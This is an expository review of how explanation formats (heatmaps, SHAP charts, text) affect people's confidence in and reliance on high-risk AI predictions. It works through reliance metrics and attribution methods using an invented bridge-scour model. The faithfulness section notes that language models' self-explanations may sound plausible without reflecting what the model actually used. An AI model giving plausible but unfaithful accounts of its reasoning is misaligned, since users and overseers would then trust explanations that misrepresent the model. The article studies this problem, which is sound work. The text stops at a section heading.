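# Which explanation formats raise people's confidence in high-risk AI predictions, and whether that confidence is warranted

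## What it means to be confident in an AI prediction and to rely on it well

An AI system alerts the engineer in charge of a road bridge that its foundation has a 60% risk of failing in the next flood. The system bases this estimate on data from sonar on the riverbed and a camera on the pier. The engineer can close the bridge, send divers down to look, or treat the alert as a false alarm. Each choice has drawbacks, and the engineer must choose before anyone can know whether the prediction was right.

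A percentage alone gives the engineer little information. Such systems usually use machine learning, in which a program called a model learns from past cases how to turn inputs into predictions. Its calculations are too numerous for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to fill this gap by attaching to each prediction an explanation of what produced it. The explanation may be a picture with the important regions coloured in, a written summary, or a scenario in which the prediction would have been different.

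Developers hope that explanations will make doubtful users more confident and credulous users more careful, but these aims are hard to achieve together. *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of user in the construction industry. Site managers receive recommendations on schedules, costs and safety risks from systems whose workings they cannot see, and they may lack the confidence or understanding to evaluate them. Yet people also accept automated recommendations too early and undervalue their own knowledge of the site. An explanation that makes everyone more confident in every alert, including false alarms, helps only the doubtful users.

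### Confidence, trust and reliance

"Confidence" can mean several things, and an explanation that raises one may not change the others. Model confidence is the score the AI attaches to its own prediction, 60% in the engineer's case. User confidence is how sure a person says they are, either of the AI's prediction or of their own decision after seeing it. These two kinds of user confidence differ when someone overrules the AI. An engineer who knows that the sonar has been faulty since March may therefore have no confidence in the prediction but feel quite certain about keeping the bridge open.

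Even a model's confidence score may need a separate measure of reliability beside it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom a series of AI assessments of skin lesions. Each included a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a separate reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training images. A panel could pair a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11, meaning that the prediction was nearly certain but the image bore little resemblance to the training images.

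After each of 15 cases, Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness, and its quality. Participants barely distinguished between the three, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in how scales are worded, at least when lay users fill them in.

Measuring people's confidence in their own decisions requires a different question. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Before and after showing the AI's advice, they asked "How confident do you feel in your decision?" on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two answers measures how much the advice changed the person's confidence, regardless of what the AI advised.

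Reported trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the last case. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI." Longer standard instruments include the Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA) and the newer Trust in AI Scale. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for an optimisation tool. The mean TiA total rose from 56.4 to 59.9 when the explanation took the form of rules, and it also rose with visual and written explanations. People thought better of the tool, but a trust questionnaire cannot show whether they used it better.

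Reliance is a matter of behaviour, namely whether a person accepts or rejects the AI's prediction. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used two common measures of it in an experiment on predicting which university students would drop out. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's suggestion. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it can be calculated only when people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. In that experiment, reported trust correlated only weakly with reliance.

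According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. An engineer may distrust the alert system and still close the bridge, since people could die if a true alert is ignored. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a somewhat closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The same paper found that people who drew on the underlying evidence reported less willingness to rely on the system, while those who drew on its explanations reported more.

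Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight of the experiments recorded user confidence, and all 22 included some behavioural measure because the review required one. The participants were novices in 20 of the experiments, so even these better-measured studies provide little evidence about engineers.

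### What an explanation contains and what it looks like

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, advise designers to decide what an explanation should convey (its content) separately from how to deliver it (its format). Love and colleagues give two invented building-site cases that differ in content. In one, a model predicts an 82% chance of delay, and the explanation lists the five factors that most influenced the prediction, with the subcontractor's poor reliability score at the top. If an explanation also gives a number for how far each factor pushed the prediction up or down, its content is called a feature attribution.

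In the other case, a model predicts a 72% chance of a serious incident on a high-rise project. The explanation describes a changed site for which the model would predict 28%, with fewer than 20% inexperienced workers instead of 40% and scaffolding inspections twice a week instead of once. The changed site is a counterfactual, an altered input for which the model would have given a different prediction. A supervisor could get either explanation as a sentence or a diagram.

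An experiment can change an explanation's format while keeping its content the same. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did this by showing participants the same feature attributions as red and green highlighting in a data table, as a bar chart, or as running text. If people behave differently in such an experiment, the format is the likely cause. Comparing a heatmap (an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced the prediction) with a written counterfactual changes both content and format, so the result can't be attributed to either alone. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) had already classified content and presentation separately, and found eight forms of presentation in use, with text by far the most frequent.

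### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Explanations of any content or format can misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that readers easily confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

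Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces a paragraph for each of a model's decisions. Its output will sound right because training rewarded it for sounding like a human explanation, but nothing ties that output to the model's calculations. Such a generator, trained on old inspection reports, could write a persuasive paragraph about erosion under the bridge even if the riverbed had played no part in the alert. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes a similar criticism of large language models that explain their own answers, because their training favours explanations that people find plausible over faithful ones.

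People cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one. Human ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation seems, even when raters are asked how accurate it is. A test of faithfulness has to use the model. One method is to erase the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes; if it does not, the ranking was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather grade explanations on a scale than pass or fail them, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

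An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

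The thought experiment is extreme, but it shows that faithfulness and good reliance need separate tests. It also suggests why faithfulness still matters to someone who only wants good decisions. The punctuation trick works only while ugly explanations happen to accompany wrong predictions, and users can't tell when that stops being true. Love and colleagues describe a case in which a faithful explanation would have been useful. Deep-learning models seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but they relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new clinical settings.

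### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the gap D

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Measuring only one of these errors can make a bad interface look good. For example, an interface that scared people into rejecting every prediction would eliminate over-reliance while making them reject every correct one. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, 13 measured over-reliance by name and eight measured under-reliance by name, so at least five reported the first without the second.

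What the engineer needs is calibrated reliance, which means accepting right predictions often and wrong ones seldom. The difference between two acceptance rates expresses it in one number:

D = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". D is 1 for a person who accepts every right prediction and rejects every wrong one. It is 0 when the person accepts wrong predictions at the same rate as right ones, whether that rate is high or low.

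Suppose an AI makes 100 yes/no predictions and gets 80 right. Three groups of people see the predictions, each group through a different interface. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right decision.

| | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 60 | 10 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
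| Interface B | 72 | 18 | 72 + 2 = 74 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
| Interface C | 72 | 6 | 72 + 14 = 86 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Always accept | 80 | 20 | 80 + 0 = 80 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Interface B beats interface A by four correct decisions, and a developer who measured accuracy alone would choose it. Yet the users of B cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones at all. They do better only because they accept more, and most of what there is to accept is right. A little algebra separates the two influences. Let p be the share of predictions that are right and a the share that people accept. Then:

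share of correct decisions = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a + 2p(1 − p)D

When p is 0.8, this becomes 0.20 + 0.60a + 0.32D. For interface A, where people accept 70 of the 100 predictions, the sum is 0.20 + 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.70. For B, it is 0.20 + 0.54 + 0 = 0.74. Moving from A to B adds 12 points because people accept more predictions, and removes 8 because they no longer judge which ones to accept. For interface C, D contributes 19 of the 86 points.

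When D is zero, the formula reduces to a result that Schoeffer and colleagues prove for people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI is right more than half the time, these people's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of recommendations they accept, up to the AI's accuracy. Anything that makes people more compliant, even an empty explanation, will then look like an improvement.

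A person improves on the AI's accuracy only by rejecting more wrong predictions than right ones. Users of C do this, rejecting 14 wrong predictions and 8 right ones. Users of A have some real ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they reject 10 wrong predictions and 20 right ones, so they would have done better to accept everything. In a small sample, people can also beat the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets 60 of 100 recommendations right, people who accept 95 of the 100 at random have about a 31% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

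*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a real example of the drift towards interface B. It reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the usual name in the literature for calibrated reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper does not treat the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Explanations may still have helped by an amount too small to detect, but the gain in appropriate reliance does not show that they did.

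Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a family of scores, F-beta, that can count accepting a wrong prediction as worse than rejecting a right one. On the version they call F0.5, interface A scores 0.83 and interface B 0.82, which reverses their order by accuracy, while C still leads with 0.92. Even this is too coarse for a bridge, because it doesn't distinguish accepting a false alarm, which closes a sound bridge, from accepting a false all-clear, which leaves traffic on a failing one. An evaluator who cares about the difference would have to calculate D separately for alerts and all-clears.

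### Measures that begin with a first decision

Acceptance does not always mean that the AI had any influence. An engineer who already believed that the bridge was unsafe, and then accepts the alert, would have closed it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. With each of the three steps either right or wrong there are eight possible sequences. They set aside the four in which the AI merely confirms the person's first answer, and build two ratios from the rest:

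RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases in which the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person switched, divided by all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases in which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the person held firm, divided by all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

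A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance, both in the strict sense that the person's own answer differed from the AI's and they resolved the disagreement badly. Ideally, both ratios equal 1. In a yes/no task, when the person and the AI disagree, RAIR is the acceptance rate for right advice and 1 − RSR is the acceptance rate for wrong advice, so RAIR + RSR − 1 equals D calculated on those cases alone.

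In the hotel-review experiment, each of the 199 participants saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. About half of the participants also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues interpret these results as a reduction in under-reliance with no clear increase in over-reliance. D among disagreements, which they did not test, was roughly 0.01 without explanations and 0.08 with them, an improvement that still leaves it close to no discrimination at all.

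The explanations did not change participants' reported trust in the AI, but those who reported more trust switched more often to right advice and also gave way more often to wrong advice, as with interface B. Schemmer and colleagues also set a much stricter standard for achieving appropriate reliance, which their participants did not meet: the person and the AI together must outperform either of them alone.

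Researchers have adopted RAIR and RSR. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in ten of their 22 experiments and RSR in nine, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses both definitions unchanged.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated closely related rates for ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time and gave it up 20% of the time. D among disagreements is therefore 0.34 − 0.20, or 0.14. People mostly kept their first answer and were only modestly more likely to switch when the AI was right.

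Berger and colleagues describe such behaviour with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. The method converts both acceptance rates into positions on a normal curve. The distance between the positions, d′, measures the ability to discriminate. The negative of their average, c, measures the leaning, and a positive c means reluctance to take advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and strong reluctance. In the datasets that included explanations, Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

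The advantage of d′ is that it does not shrink just because someone accepts nearly every prediction. A person who accepts 99% of right predictions and 95% of wrong ones has a D of only 0.04 but a d′ of about 0.7, the same as the users of interface A. A psychologist may consider this person and those users equally perceptive. But D is the better guide for people who have to drive over the bridge, because it measures what users did with the predictions.

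People who are asked for a first decision may anchor on it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept RAIR low in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the AI's recommendation at once, partly because many real decisions include no independent human judgement beforehand. In monitoring, for example, the engineer would not have been thinking about that bridge that day without the alert, so there is no first decision from which to calculate RAIR or RSR. Calculating D requires only the final decision and the correct answer, but the correct answer can also be hard to find. If the engineer closes and repairs the bridge, nobody will learn whether it would have failed. Experimenters avoid this problem by using past cases whose outcomes they already know.

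### A bridge model small enough to check by hand

The alert on the engineer's screen could have come from a model with just two inputs. This one is invented, and far simpler than anything an engineer would use, but anyone can verify an explanation of it with pencil and paper:

risk = 0.1 × (1 + s) × (1 + c)

Here s is the scour depth in metres, where scour is the loss of soil from the foundation caused by the current. The value of c is 1 if the camera shows a wide crack in the pier and 0 otherwise. For depths from 0 to 4 metres, the risk is between 0.1 and 1. The system issues an alert when the risk reaches 0.25.

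A sound pier with no scour has a risk of 0.10. A wide crack alone doubles the risk to 0.20, which is too low for an alert, while 2 metres of scour alone triple it to 0.30, which is high enough. With both, the risk is 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.60, the figure the engineer received. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the crack adds 0.10 to the risk without scour and 0.30 with 2 metres of scour.

An explanation that attributed the alert to heavy lorries would be unfaithful to this model, which has no input for traffic, even if it sounded sensible to someone who had watched the lorries go by. An explanation that cited the scour and the crack would be faithful, but the alert could still be wrong. Suppose driftwood had caused a false sonar reading and the true scour was 0.2 metres. The risk would then be 0.1 × 1.2 × 2 = 0.24, just under the threshold, and the system would not have issued an alert. An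 engineer who sees only "60%" has no way to suspect this, but one who sees "scour: 2 metres" and remembers that divers found the foundation almost fully covered a week ago has a reason to reject this alert and not the next one.

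## Heatmaps and charts

One input to the bridge model is whether the camera shows a wide crack, which another model predicts from a photograph. An engineer who doubts that prediction can look at a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photograph that led to it. The engineer can then see whether the model reported a crack because of a dark line across the pier, which is a good reason, or because of the shadow of a railing, which is not. For inputs that are already numbers, such as scour depth, developers usually draw a bar chart with one bar per input.

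### From activations to a heatmap

The model that processes the photograph is often a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes the image through a series of layers, each with many filters. A filter slides across the previous layer's output and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. These numbers, or activations, are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Training determines each filter's pattern, so one filter may respond to thin dark lines and another to stains.

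Heatmap methods usually start from the last convolutional layer because its feature maps capture complex patterns and still record where each one occurred, information that later layers lose. But a feature map doesn't show how a pattern affected the prediction. For example, a stain in an image may have counted towards the label "crack", against it or not at all. Each map therefore needs a weight that represents its effect.

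Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the weight from the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score for "crack" would change if an activation rose slightly. Their method averages the gradient over each feature map, multiplies the map by that average and adds up the results:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

Here y is the score for "crack", A_k(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap keeps only the regions that raise the crack score.

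Suppose a network had just two feature maps of four cells each, one for lines and one for stains, with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2:

| Cell | Line map | Stain map | 0.5 × line − 0.2 × stain | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heatmap is brightest at the top right, where the line is strongest, and dark over the stain. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In VGG, a widely used CNN, the last grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and a hairline crack appears as a broad glow.

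Gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. Once a score has levelled off, small changes barely affect it, even in a region the network needs. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Grad-CAM assigned its largest weight to the feature map covering the subject's head. When the network received only that region, its score rose less than it did for either of two regions with smaller weights.

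Their alternative, Score-CAM, finds the weights by experiment:

1. Enlarge feature map k to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The result is a mask, M_k.
2. Multiply the image X by the mask, which leaves visible only what the feature map covers.
3. Run the network on the masked image and subtract its score for a baseline image X_b, such as a blank one: g_k = y(X × M_k) − y(X_b).
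4. Convert these gains into weights that add up to 1, w_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j), and combine the feature maps as in Grad-CAM.

If the line region on its own raised the score by 3 and the stain region on its own raised it by 0, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05. The top right cell would get 3.8 and the top left 0.15. Because these weights cannot be negative, the heatmap would still faintly highlight the stain.

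Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals. They kept the half of each image that the heatmap ranked highest and blanked out the rest. The network's score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM better identified the parts of the image that the score depended on. However, the test resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights, which gave that method an advantage.

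### Dividing a risk between scour and crack

Explaining the bridge model's prediction means dividing the increase in risk between scour and a crack. The risk is 0.10 with neither and 0.60 with both, so the increase to divide is 0.50. But scour adds 0.20 to the risk of a sound pier and 0.40 to that of a cracked one, so it is unclear which figure should count as its contribution.

Game theorists faced the same problem when dividing a payout among players who had earned it together. To calculate each player's share, called the Shapley value, they add the players one at a time, record how much each one changes the payout, and average those changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this method to machine learning as SHAP, which treats the inputs as players and the prediction as the payout. Inputs that have not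 yet been added take a baseline value, here no scour or no crack.

| Order | Scour adds | Crack adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scour first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Crack first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The baseline and the two contributions add up to the prediction: 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

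where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the prediction when only those inputs have their real values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2, as in the table.

The number of input combinations doubles with each added input. A model with 15 inputs has 32,768 combinations, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has far too many to try, so SHAP software estimates the Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes two main approaches. One samples some of the combinations, and the other uses shortcuts that work only for a particular type of model.

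A bar chart of the result would look like this:

```
Scour: 2 metres    ███████████████  +0.30
Wide crack: yes    ██████████       +0.20

Baseline risk 0.10, predicted risk 0.60
```

SHAP software also offers two more elaborate charts. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, leading from the baseline to the prediction. A force plot packs all the bars into one strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots on 546 people, using a model that predicted house prices. Participants understood bar charts and waterfall plots equally well, even on questions about how the contributions add up, which waterfall plots are meant to make clear. They seemed to understand force plots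 less well. Experience with charts or AI made no difference to these results.

A reader can understand the chart's arithmetic and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Filling the scour hole would lower the risk from 0.60 to 0.20 and end the alert. But an engineer who sees +0.30 beside scour may think the repair would lower the risk only to 0.30, which is still high enough for an alert. The bar shows scour's average effect over the different orders in which the factors can be added, and no single repair has that effect.

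The bars also depend on the baseline. If the developers had chosen a more typical bridge with 1 metre of scour, the baseline risk would be 0.20, and the same calculation would give scour 0.15 and the crack 0.25. The crack would then have the longer bar, even though the model and the bridge were the same. Both charts are faithful, but one shows why this bridge is riskier than a perfect one, and the other why it is riskier than a typical one. Unless a chart states its baseline, the engineer has to guess which comparison it shows.

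### Four methods on cracked bridge decks

Samsami and Nassar (2026), in *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, tested these methods on photographs of concrete bridge decks. They trained three networks to sort small patches of deck into cracked and uncracked. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small were CNNs, and ViT-Tiny was a vision transformer, a newer design that handles position differently. They made heatmaps for each network with Score-CAM and two relatives of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to places with a strong local response, and Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the activations regardless of what the network predicted. They also used SHAP on the CNNs, treating every pixel as an input.

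Samsami and Nassar measured faithfulness with two tests. The deletion test blurs each image in 30 steps, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, and tracks the network's probability of "crack". If the heatmap is faithful, the probability drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful heatmap gives a large area. The gap between the two areas, insertion minus deletion, should be well above zero.

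A civil engineer then rated 71 of the heatmaps, each laid over its photograph, without knowing which method or network had produced it. A score of 3 meant the highlighted region fully captured the crack, 2 meant it captured part of the crack, and 1 meant it missed the crack.

| Method | Gap, ResNet-18 | Gap, MobileNetV3 | Gap, ViT-Tiny | Mean rating, all networks | Mean rating, CNNs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
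| Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 2.32 | 2.75 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.44 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Score-CAM | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 2.28 | 2.62 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.53 | not run | 1.13 | 1.13 |

SHAP was among the more faithful methods on the CNNs, yet the engineer gave it 1.13 out of 3, against 2.32 for Grad-CAM++. The difference is larger on the CNNs alone, where Grad-CAM++ scored 2.75, because the transformer's poor heatmaps lowered every method's average except SHAP's. SHAP probably rated poorly because it scattered its highlights over many small clusters of pixels, while the other methods produced a continuous highlight along the crack.

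Samsami and Nassar's figures don't quite support their conclusion that an agency choosing by faithfulness alone would pick SHAP and end up with explanations that inspectors can't use. SHAP had the largest gap on MobileNetV3 but only the third largest on ResNet-18. Averaged over the two networks, Score-CAM's gap was slightly larger than SHAP's, at 0.54 against 0.51. The engineer also liked Score-CAM, so an agency could have had explanations that were both faithful and usable. Score-CAM is slow, though, because it runs the network once for every feature map. It took about half a second per image on ResNet-18, nearly 100 times as long as Grad-CAM++.

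The ratings come from one person, who saw only 15 SHAP heatmaps and four to nine for each pairing of method and network. Another inspector might read scattered pixels differently, and one person's ratings don't show how much inspectors disagree. Samsami and Nassar call the ratings preliminary for this reason and plan to recruit several certified inspectors.

They also made heatmaps only for cracks that the networks had correctly detected. All three networks were more than 90% accurate overall, but they missed between 35% and 44% of the cracked patches, and between 17% and 25% of the patches they flagged had no crack. Inspectors most need help with those errors. It is still unclear whether a false alarm produces a heatmap that looks wrong or one that convincingly highlights a harmless joint.

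### Heatmaps that learn from inspectors' eyes

Developers can train a network to produce heatmaps that inspectors will find plausible. In *Inspector gaze-guided multitask learning for explainable structural damage assessment*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded where inspectors looked in photographs of damaged structures. They then trained a network, XIDLE-Net, to both classify the level of damage and predict a map of the inspectors' gaze. The predicted map serves as the explanation. XIDLE-Net classified 78.1% of images correctly, more than the other methods tested, and its maps scored 39.7% better than those of Grad-CAM on an ordinary CNN.

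That 39.7% measures agreement with inspectors' gaze, so it is evidence of plausibility. Training favors maps that resemble human gaze, much as it favored text that sounded like a human explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's generator. Other programs predict gaze without assessing damage. *Comparative analysis of saliency map algorithms in capturing visual priorities* tested three of them against the gaze of building inspectors. Such a program could draw a convincing map over any photograph, whether or not the damage prediction beside it was correct.

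The case for XIDLE-Net is stronger than for such a program, because both of its tasks use the same internal processing of the image. Learning where inspectors look may lead the network to extract information from those places and use it to classify the damage. The improved accuracy is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the classifier could still be using something in the background. A deletion test on the gaze maps would help determine which parts of the image the classifier uses.

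Faithfulness is worth testing because a heatmap that often finds the crack can still do poorly on it, as Samsami and Nassar's transformer shows. On a second set of photographs, with the cracks outlined by hand, the brightest pixel in Score-CAM's heatmaps for the transformer fell inside the crack 62% of the time, compared with 50% and 54% for the two CNNs. On the bridge decks, however, Score-CAM had a negative gap with the transformer, so blurring or restoring the highlighted pixels did not affect the prediction as it should have. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different photographs.

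Developers also have to decide whose gaze a heatmap should imitate. *Evaluating Human Expert Knowledge in Damage Assessment Using Eye Tracking* recorded the gaze of expert and novice inspectors to study how expertise affects inspection. A heatmap trained on novices' gaze might reproduce their oversights, and a novice would still find it plausible.

Making a heatmap look right does not in itself make it more faithful. When a faithful heatmap highlights the shadow of a railing, the engineer learns that the network has made a mistake. A heatmap trained to match where an inspector looks would tend to highlight the pier instead, so the engineer could miss the mistake.

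### Whether drawing an explanation raises confidence

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues showed untrained participants heatmaps from two networks that had made identical predictions, and the participants could tell which network was stronger. Such a comparison is useful to someone buying a system, but an engineer with a single alert has no second heatmap to compare it with. The experiment also did not compare heatmaps with text explanations.

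*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) describes an experiment, also published as a separate paper in 2025, that compared bar charts with bulleted lists. Each display was used for three types of explanation: feature attributions, rules (such as "a family history of obesity and no exercise lead to this prediction") and counterfactuals. A control group saw the AI's predictions without explanations. The 280 participants, recruited online, were divided equally between two tasks, predicting a person's risk of obesity and predicting a defendant's risk of reoffending, with 20 people in each group.

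Each participant assessed four cases. For each case, they gave an answer and rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale, then saw the AI's prediction and any explanation. They then picked the inputs they thought had most influenced the prediction, answered again, and rated their confidence again. The analysis of confidence covers only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

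On the obesity task, people who saw charts gained more confidence in their own answers than people who read text (F = 8.22, p < 0.01). On the reoffending task, the choice between charts and text made no difference (F = 0.04). The explanation technique had no clear effect on confidence in either task. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Delaunay gives no average difference in points on the scale, but if each of the 120 people who saw explanations in the obesity task contributed one average, an F of 8.22 would mean that the choice between charts and text accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in confidence.

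The effect is modest and may not be real. The experiment tested how display affected three measures of trust in two tasks, and only this one of the six results was significant. If display had no effect, about 6% of such experiments would still produce at least one result this strong.

Technique mattered much more for comprehension. Delaunay calculated the share of inputs people picked out that had appeared in the explanation. On the obesity task, the median was about 0.9 for rules, a little over 0.5 for feature attributions and about 0.3 for counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a counterfactual often mentions only one or two inputs, so anyone who adds a few guesses gets a low score. But the differences between techniques were strong in both tasks (F = 31.42 for obesity and 16.24 for reoffending).

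Charts made people more confident in their answers but did not help them understand the explanation better. On the obesity task, people who read attributions or rules as text recalled more of the listed inputs than people who saw them as charts. Delaunay suspects that charts look complicated and so give the impression that more effort went into them. If so, the extra confidence was unwarranted. Whether people saw charts or text had no clear overall effect on how often they switched to the AI's prediction (F = 0.12) or on their reported trust in the AI (F = 0.55).

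A medical experiment produced less favorable results for charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and habits, to compare SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 resets one input to its baseline and reports how far the prediction falls. For the bridge model, it gives scour 0.40 and the crack 0.30. These are the true effects of removing each problem alone, but they add up to 0.70, more than the 0.50 to be attributed. For one invented patient with a 31.9% risk, the six listed contributions added up to about 108 percentage points.

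The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. All participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. These trust ratings are about the explanation, whereas Delaunay's participants rated confidence in their own answers.

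Both groups preferred Occlusion-1 overall. Among the public, its text version scored 0.80 points higher than the SHAP chart for understanding and 0.46 higher for trust, while its chart version was no easier to understand than SHAP. Rago and colleagues suggest that people may prefer Occlusion-1, the simpler method, largely because they like text.

The two versions of Occlusion-1 had the same content, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of format. The public found text about one point easier to understand than a chart, while the students found no difference. The public trusted text more by 0.35 points and the students trusted charts more by 0.37, though either difference could be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that people trust an explanation more when it is shown as a chart.

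Rago and colleagues also asked people to choose, from four definitions, what the percentages in the explanations meant. For SHAP, neither group did reliably better than guessing. Only the students beat chance on Occlusion-1, even though its definition had appeared in plain words above every chart and list. Most participants could still name the input with the largest percentage. An engineer who reads a SHAP chart this way would know to check the sonar first, but might be wrong about whether filling the hole would end the alert.

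## Natural-language explanations and summaries

An engineer who misreads a bar chart might understand a few sentences better. Text can state the baseline, go through the contributions in order and end with the predicted risk, all without a legend. But it can also include claims that a bar chart can't show, such as how a crack formed, and some of those claims may be false. How likely false claims are depends on how the developer produces the text.

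### Templates, narrators and image descriptions

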